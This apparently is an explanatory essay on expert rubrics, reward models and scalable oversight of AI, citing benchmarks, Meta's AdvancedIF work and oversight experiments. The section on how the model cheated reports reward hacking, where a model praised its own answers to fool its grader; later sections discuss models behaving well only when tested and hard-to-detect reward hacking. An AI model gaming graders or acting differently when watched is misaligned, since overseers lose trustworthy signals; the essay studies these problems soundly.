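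Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) includes human scores for comparison. The task is to rewrite the live collaboration system of a document editor that kept crashing. Two senior engineers' versions scored 89 and 96, while Claude Fable 5 scored 91 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63. Fable 5 may have matched the engineers on this codebase, or the rubric may not capture the remaining differences between good rewrites. Fable 5 reached only 34.7% on Snorkel's stricter measure, so a high score on one expert rubric is a poor guide to general engineering judgment.

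Surge AI uses automatic grading when experts have fixed the rules in advance. In June 2026 it published HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark in which agents must follow expert-written company handbooks of up to 124 pages. No leading model scored above 25%, and the failures included firing employees without authorisation and sending expired medical records to insurers. A program can detect these errors without taste because an expert has already written down what the company allows.

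Brendan Foody, who heads the rival data company Mercor, also hires eminent experts to help build evaluations. Being eminent or having a degree doesn't prove that someone can turn good judgment into rubric items that others can apply.

### What happened when rubrics became the reward

The stronger case for rubrics is that training on them improves models, whereas a benchmark only measures them. The best-documented example is a project by Meta for which Surge supplied the human work. The project's paper, *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), presents a test of how well models follow complicated instructions. The test has 1,645 prompts. Each prompt's writer also wrote a rubric of up to 20 items for it, which other people then reviewed.

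One prompt asks for hiking suggestions in the Ozarks. Its rubric requires the answer to recommend five to eight hikes, put each trail's name in a header that is bold, italic and underlined, order the hikes from shortest to longest, and replace two trails from the previous answer. This checklist doesn't cover whether the hikes are any good, so an answer that recommended dull ones could still get full marks.

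Experts couldn't write a rubric for every training prompt, so the researchers trained a copy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on thousands of expert rubrics and had it write the rest. They scored its rubrics against experts' rubrics for prompts it hadn't seen, using F1, which combines the share of the model's items that the experts also listed with the share of the experts' items that the model found. Training raised the model's score from 0.639 to 0.790, where 1 is a perfect match.

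They then trained another copy as the grader, using experts' item-by-item verdicts. Its F1 score for agreement with the experts rose from 0.515 to 0.728. For a rubric with d items, the grader gives each item a verdict v of 1 or 0, and the model in training receives

R = 1 if v₁ = v₂ = … = v_d = 1, and R = 0 otherwise

This standard is severe because a model that meets each of seven items 95% of the time, independently, will meet all seven only about 70% of the time. The researchers also tried rewarding the fraction of items met, and an equal mix of the two rewards. The strict reward scored highest on AdvancedIF, with 58.1% against 53.6% for the fraction. The paper reports 55.7% for the mix, although the three category scores behind that figure average only 52.8%. Part of the strict reward's advantage probably comes from the test, which also counts an answer as correct only if it meets every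 item.

Llama 4 Maverick scored 51.4% before this training, so it gained 6.7 percentage points. Surge AI advertises "a 13% gain" from using human-crafted rubrics as the reward. That figure is the same improvement relative to the starting score, and the rubrics used as rewards came from the model that had learned from the experts, not directly from the experts. This makes the result stronger evidence against the idea that training needs an expert at every step, because a few thousand examples of expert work taught a model to write usable rubrics for many more prompts.

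The gains were smaller on tests from outside the project. The score on MultiChallenge, which covers long conversations, rose from 37.4% to 40.3%, and the score on IFEval, an older test on which leading models already get nearly full marks, went from 89.9% to 90.0%. The researchers had told the prompt writers to avoid ambiguous requests and to write criteria that a grader could check separately, so the work on which rubrics succeeded was chosen to suit them.

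Other groups were trying the same idea. He and colleagues mention *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Gunjal and others, which mainly used model-written rubrics and smaller models. In June 2026, Surge AI reported that a small model gained 10.1 points on MultiChallenge and 8.5 on AdvancedIF after training on 1,000 expert-written rubrics. This is good evidence from Chen's own company that models can learn from written rubrics.

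### How the model cheated

Chen was guessing when he said that a badly chosen score had filled AI fiction with metaphors, but the researchers on the Meta project observed reward hacking in their own training runs. The model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the grader gave those answers higher scores as a result. Untrained graders were especially prone to this error.

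He and colleagues responded by adding two items to every rubric. One checked that the answer was free of odd material such as wordy self-evaluation, and the other checked that it was complete, with no sentence cut off at the end. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that the cheating came back when they removed the items.

Adding items to the checklist therefore fixed a problem the checklist had caused, which is a point in favour of rubrics. But the first version lacked those items because nobody had foreseen the trick, and the reward couldn't reveal it because the cheating answers scored well. Somebody had to read the answers and notice that the praise was out of place, which took attention more than expertise. A lawyer might be needed to spot a subtler trick, such as legal advice that cites a real case for a point the court never decided.

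### The condo sale

Professional advice often goes wrong by leaving something out, and a short list of checks is weakest at catching omissions. In the tax benchmark in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. American homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale.

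The agent correctly told her that both dates qualify, but not when she would stop qualifying. For a sale at the end of August 2027, the five-year window starts at the end of August 2022 and contains just two years before she moved out. If she sold any later, she could lose the tax break. OpenAI's Astra left out this deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus included it in all five.

Astra's answer would pass a shallow checklist because it compares the two dates, applies the residence rule and reaches the right conclusion. A tax adviser would notice that it doesn't warn the client about the deadline. Sales fall through, and a client who doesn't know about the deadline can't ask about it. The adviser could then add "warns that eligibility ends around the end of August 2027" to the rubric, and a grader who knew nothing about tax could apply it.

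That item is useless for the next client. The adviser could write a general one, such as "warns of any deadline that could change the advice", but the grader would then need the expertise to know which deadlines matter. Surge's tax experts write criteria for each of the benchmark's 50 assignments. In another assignment, a company believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states. An expert has to find that problem once before anyone can test whether an agent finds it.

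An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of its criteria, so an answer could leave out Anna's deadline and still pass a rubric of 20 equally weighted items. Cognition's blocking criteria would prevent this if the expert had marked the deadline as essential.

Few attempts come near the threshold. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest pass rate, 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Opus 5.5 at 9.2%. If each model tried every assignment five times, these are 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, so the order means little. In one failure, Opus told a separating couple that they weren't legally married and based its retirement advice on that claim, which Surge AI presents as an assumption Opus hadn't verified.

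### Who judges, and in what form

Chen's contrast between taste and checklists combines two choices: whether the judge has the relevant skill, and whether the judge gives one overall verdict or scores listed criteria.

| Who judges | One overall verdict | Listed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without the relevant skill | A two-second vote on a public leaderboard | Three formal checks on a poem about the moon |
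| An expert | A professional writer choosing the better story, or a maintainer deciding whether to accept a change | A maintainer's blocking criteria, or a tax adviser's list for the condo sale |

Chen's examples are good evidence against both kinds of unskilled judging, but not against experts who use a checklist, a combination that Surge sells and uses in Hemingway-bench.

Chen made a stronger claim in an August 2026 post, which appears in Plushcap's list of Surge's posts. He wrote that "taste isn't a reasoning problem" and that "you can't rubric your way from 'correct' to 'great.'" This would rule out even the expert's list, at least for the best work. The claim is plainly true of the hiking rubric, which has no item that a great answer would meet and a merely correct one would fail. It's less convincing for code, where maintainers have turned some of their views on good design into criteria.

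How well a written rubric works depends largely on whether the person or model applying it needs the same skill as its author. Anyone can check whether an answer mentions August 2027, so the expert who wrote that item doesn't have to do the grading. If an item asks whether a poem's imagery is surprising, the expert still has to grade it, and the rubric is only a reminder of what to look for.

To test Chen's stronger claim directly, researchers could have the same experts spend half their time writing rubrics and half comparing answers, train one copy of a model on each set of data, and ask other experts to judge the two models' work blind. He et al. compared three ways of turning a rubric into a reward, but they didn't train a model on expert preferences for comparison. Their results show that rubrics can make a model better at following instructions, but not whether the same experts would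 have taught it more by choosing between answers.

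## What expert judgment can do for the oversight of capable models

A maintainer reviewing a change and a novelist choosing the better story can recognise good work when they see it. As models improve, they produce more work that few people can judge that way, and some that nobody can. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight, though Chen uses the term for an easier problem.

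### Two meanings of scalable oversight

According to a summary of the July 2025 No Priors podcast episode *With SurgeAI Founder and CEO Edwin Chen*, Surge AI does its own research on scalable oversight. Chen described this as people and models working together to produce better data than either could alone. For example, a model might write a basic draft of a story, which a person then edits. Surge builds the interfaces and tools that make this efficient, and it advertises "elite human expertise" together with "tools for scalable oversight".

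The research definition of scalable oversight is stricter. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, and to keep doing so after the models reach broadly human-level performance. Chen co-wrote the paper, so he knows this definition too.

A person who edits a story can compare the draft with the finished version and see whether the changes helped, but the research problem begins when the person can't tell. The two meanings overlap when a model does the searching and a person makes the decision. Suppose a lawyer has an hour to check a model's summary of a 300-page contract, and a second model points to a clause that contradicts it. The lawyer reads the clause and rejects the summary, but couldn't have reliably caught the error alone in an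 hour.

### Why people might stay necessary

Chen told No Priors that models think differently from people and need an outside signal to keep them working towards what people want. He said some leading models put random characters into their answers, and that many customers find that only a small part of their synthetic data (training examples written by models) is useful. The random characters are a poor argument for experts, since any reader would notice them and a short program could probably detect them.

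On Lenny's Podcast, Chen said people would be needed until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He called this true almost by definition, because before AGI "there's more for the models to learn from". But models could learn some of what remains from unit tests, proof checkers or laboratory experiments rather than from people.

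Chen's forecast for AGI has also changed. In December 2025 he expected models to automate 80% of an experienced software engineer's job within one or two years, with a few more years to reach 90% and a few more again to reach 99%. That put AGI "a decade or decades away". In June 2026 he told Every that he could see it happening "within the next five years". By then he was using a lower bar: automating the average engineer's work, publishing increasingly novel research, or winning a Fields Medal or Nobel Prize. Saying he could see it happening is also weaker than predicting it. Still, if people are needed only until AGI, Chen's own account implies that their usefulness as teachers might end within five years.

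Experts may still be useful as supervisors once models know everything they could teach, just as an employer still has to check the work of an employee who knows more. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, argues for keeping people involved even after AGI, because people are by definition the better judges of what people want and their values keep changing. This argument is more durable than Chen's, but it favours asking the people an answer is for, who, like the parent who wanted an emotional thank-you speech, are often not experts.

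### From a short story to an Erdős problem

Chen's argument works best for output that an expert can judge by reading, such as a short story or a speech. Just by reading 450 words, the trained writers in Chakrabarty's studies noticed things that most general readers missed.

Checking code, tax advice and physics calculations also takes time and tools. An expert has to run the program, look up the rule or work through the equations. A skilled rater who skims may do worse than an ordinary one who checks. Expertise still helps a great deal, because the expert knows where mistakes are likely. But the work takes far longer per answer, and a model that finds the relevant evidence can save much of that time.

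When Chen couldn't judge a model's work at all, he relied on other models to explain it. Shortly before the June interview, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Chen, who as a child expected to become a pure mathematician, told Every that he "certainly" didn't understand the mathematics, so he gave the proof to Claude and Gemini and asked them to explain it to a layman. He came away believing that the proof used fairly novel techniques from algebraic geometry.

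That is a sensible way to learn about a proof but not to check one, because Chen couldn't tell whether the explanations were right, and two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake. Other people could judge the result, and OpenAI published reflections from leading mathematicians. Chen recalled that even one of these, the Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers, misread the result at first. Gowers thought the model had proved an upper bound, and feared that mathematicians would soon have little left to do. He didn't realise until the next morning that it had found a counterexample, which relieved him because that seemed an easier thing for AI to do.

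Mathematics has a way around this problem. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. Nobody needs taste or trust in the author to establish that the proof is correct. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, since Lean would also accept a proof of something slightly different. They also have to decide which theorems are worth proving, where taste matters a lot.

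Most work has no equivalent of Lean. If a model proposes a ten-year plan for developing a drug, and no available pharmacologist can fully follow the reasoning, an expert can still check parts of it and ask for evidence, but finding the plan impressive isn't enough to certify all of it.

### What happens when people judge with a model's help

Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment on whether a model can help people judge what they couldn't judge alone. They used an approach called sandwiching, which starts with a task the model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model, and researchers then compare those answers with experts' answers to see how well the non-experts did.

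Surge recruited ten participants, five for each of two tasks. One task used exam questions, many of which need specialised knowledge. The other used questions about a story of around 5,000 words and gave participants five minutes, though such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants answered 100 questions alone and another 100 while chatting with a 2022 Anthropic model, which was far weaker than today's models.

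| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Timed reading questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average participant alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Average participant with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four assisted participants voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Strongest participant alone, excluded from the rows above | 84% | 89% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

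The model's help clearly worked, but the excluded participants matter more for Chen's argument. The researchers removed the best performer on each task because sandwiching requires people who lack some skill that the model has. They couldn't fully rule out cheating, but thought one of the two was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. If so, one talented person did better than four ordinary people who used a model and had their answers pooled. This is the result Chen would expect, though two people are too few to prove much.

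The assisted participants also trusted their answers too much. When their combined vote reached 99% confidence, the maximum, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the reading questions. As a safeguard, some learned to ask the model for definitions and facts before its opinion, or for a quotation from the story that they could check.

Jain and colleagues tested a similar precaution on a larger scale. They took 1,918 sentences that careful raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate, all from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times. Its most common verdict counted as its answer, and the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict counted as its confidence. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Raters recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

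The raters were still useful where the AI's confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where it was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only showing them search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved average accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right, but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts did no better than unaided raters. With majority votes from people who saw only the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy and made about three in ten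 fewer errors than the AI alone.

Neither experiment compared experts and novices on the same task, so the evidence on expertise is indirect. The DeepMind raters had passed a general competence check but hadn't been chosen for skill at fact-checking. In a later round, when the same pool had more practice, individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, although weaker raters may also have dropped out. In that round, the evidence display no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate, so the more skilled raters needed either a different kind of help or no help.

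Formal expertise doesn't guarantee that a person will work well with an AI. Stanford Medicine's *Jonathan Chen on AI in Medicine* (2026) discusses studies in which AI alone sometimes outperformed doctors using AI tools. A doctor who overrules an AI's correct diagnosis makes the result worse, whatever the doctor's credentials. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and others, which found that people are more likely to add value when they are better at the task than the AI. That finding favours Edwin Chen's story editor today, but the editor's advantage shrinks as models get better at writing.

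Both experiments also had correct answers to compare against. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that he expects a "phase shift" when models pass human level. All the data so far come from before that point, so success at helping people judge fact-checks may not carry over to work beyond every expert's ability.

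### A quarter of a million hours

The word "scalable" can also refer to the number of answers rather than their difficulty, which is why Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" for the research problem. Numbers alone are a serious obstacle for expert judgment. If an expert spends 15 minutes on each of a million answers, the total is

1,000,000 × 0.25 hours = 250,000 hours

Those 250,000 hours would take 125 people a year, at 2,000 working hours each. At the $75 to $150 an hour that Surge reportedly advertises for specialists, the work would cost about $19 million to $38 million, which a large AI developer could afford. Ten thousand raters could finish in 25 hours each. But if only 100 people in the world could judge the answers, each would need 2,500 hours, and few leading mathematicians would give up more than a year for it. Training also can't wait that long, because a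 model in training needs a score for one batch of answers before it produces the next.

Experts could instead read a sample of a thousand answers, which would take 250 hours and give a good estimate of average quality. But if one answer in 10,000 contained a dangerous mistake, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one, while the full million would contain about 100.

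The method from the DeepMind study is a more promising way to save time. If the AI passed about 15% of answers on to experts, as it did there, they would spend roughly 36,500 hours on a million answers. But the best results relied on a majority vote of about five people per sentence, and five votes per answer would bring the total back up to more than 180,000 hours. The method also misses mistakes that the AI makes confidently.

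Developers therefore have to pass expert judgment on through a reward model, a rubric or an autograder. Every's *Can AI Learn Good Judgment* describes a small version of this, an AI copy editor being trained on the past suggestions of an editor, Kate Lee. Lee can read its edits and say when they are wrong. A grader that scores millions of answers during training gets much less correction, and the model has many chances to learn what the grader overrates. The Meta researchers caught their model praising its own answers because anyone who looked could see the praise. Reward hacking in advanced mathematics or chip design might look like excellent work to everyone except a few specialists, and eventually to them as well.

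Expert time is probably best spent on the answers that graders score highest, as well as the ones they are unsure about. Successful reward hacking will turn up among the high scores, and a grader's confidence doesn't indicate whether it has happened.

### Good answers and hidden aims

Even a perfect judge of answers could miss a dangerous model. Suppose one model gives sound tax advice because it is trying to help, and another gives the same advice because it has worked out that someone is testing it. Experts would give both the same score, however good their taste, because the difference lies in what the second model would do when nobody was checking.

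A model can also behave badly in new situations without hiding anything. Irving described a DeepMind project from around 2022 called Sparrow, whose model had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team trained it on some poetry, it still answered the questions properly but would write "incredibly horrible poetry about racism". Even the best experts would have found nothing wrong by grading the factual answers, because the problem appeared only when someone asked for a poem.

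Irving says the leading AI companies plan to combine scalable oversight with training models to have good character and monitoring them closely, including attempts to read their internal workings. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) presents another approach, in which the research organisation Transluce trains AI investigators to search for situations that make a model fail, whereas ordinary feedback records which answer people prefer.

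Experts can help oversee capable models, but this takes a different skill from choosing the better of two good answers. A security engineer may recognise that what looks like a small mistake in a program would let an intruder in, and a tax adviser may notice that a model's errors always favour the same investment firm. Both have to suspect work that looks good, which a rater whom Surge selected for recognising excellent work may never have practised.
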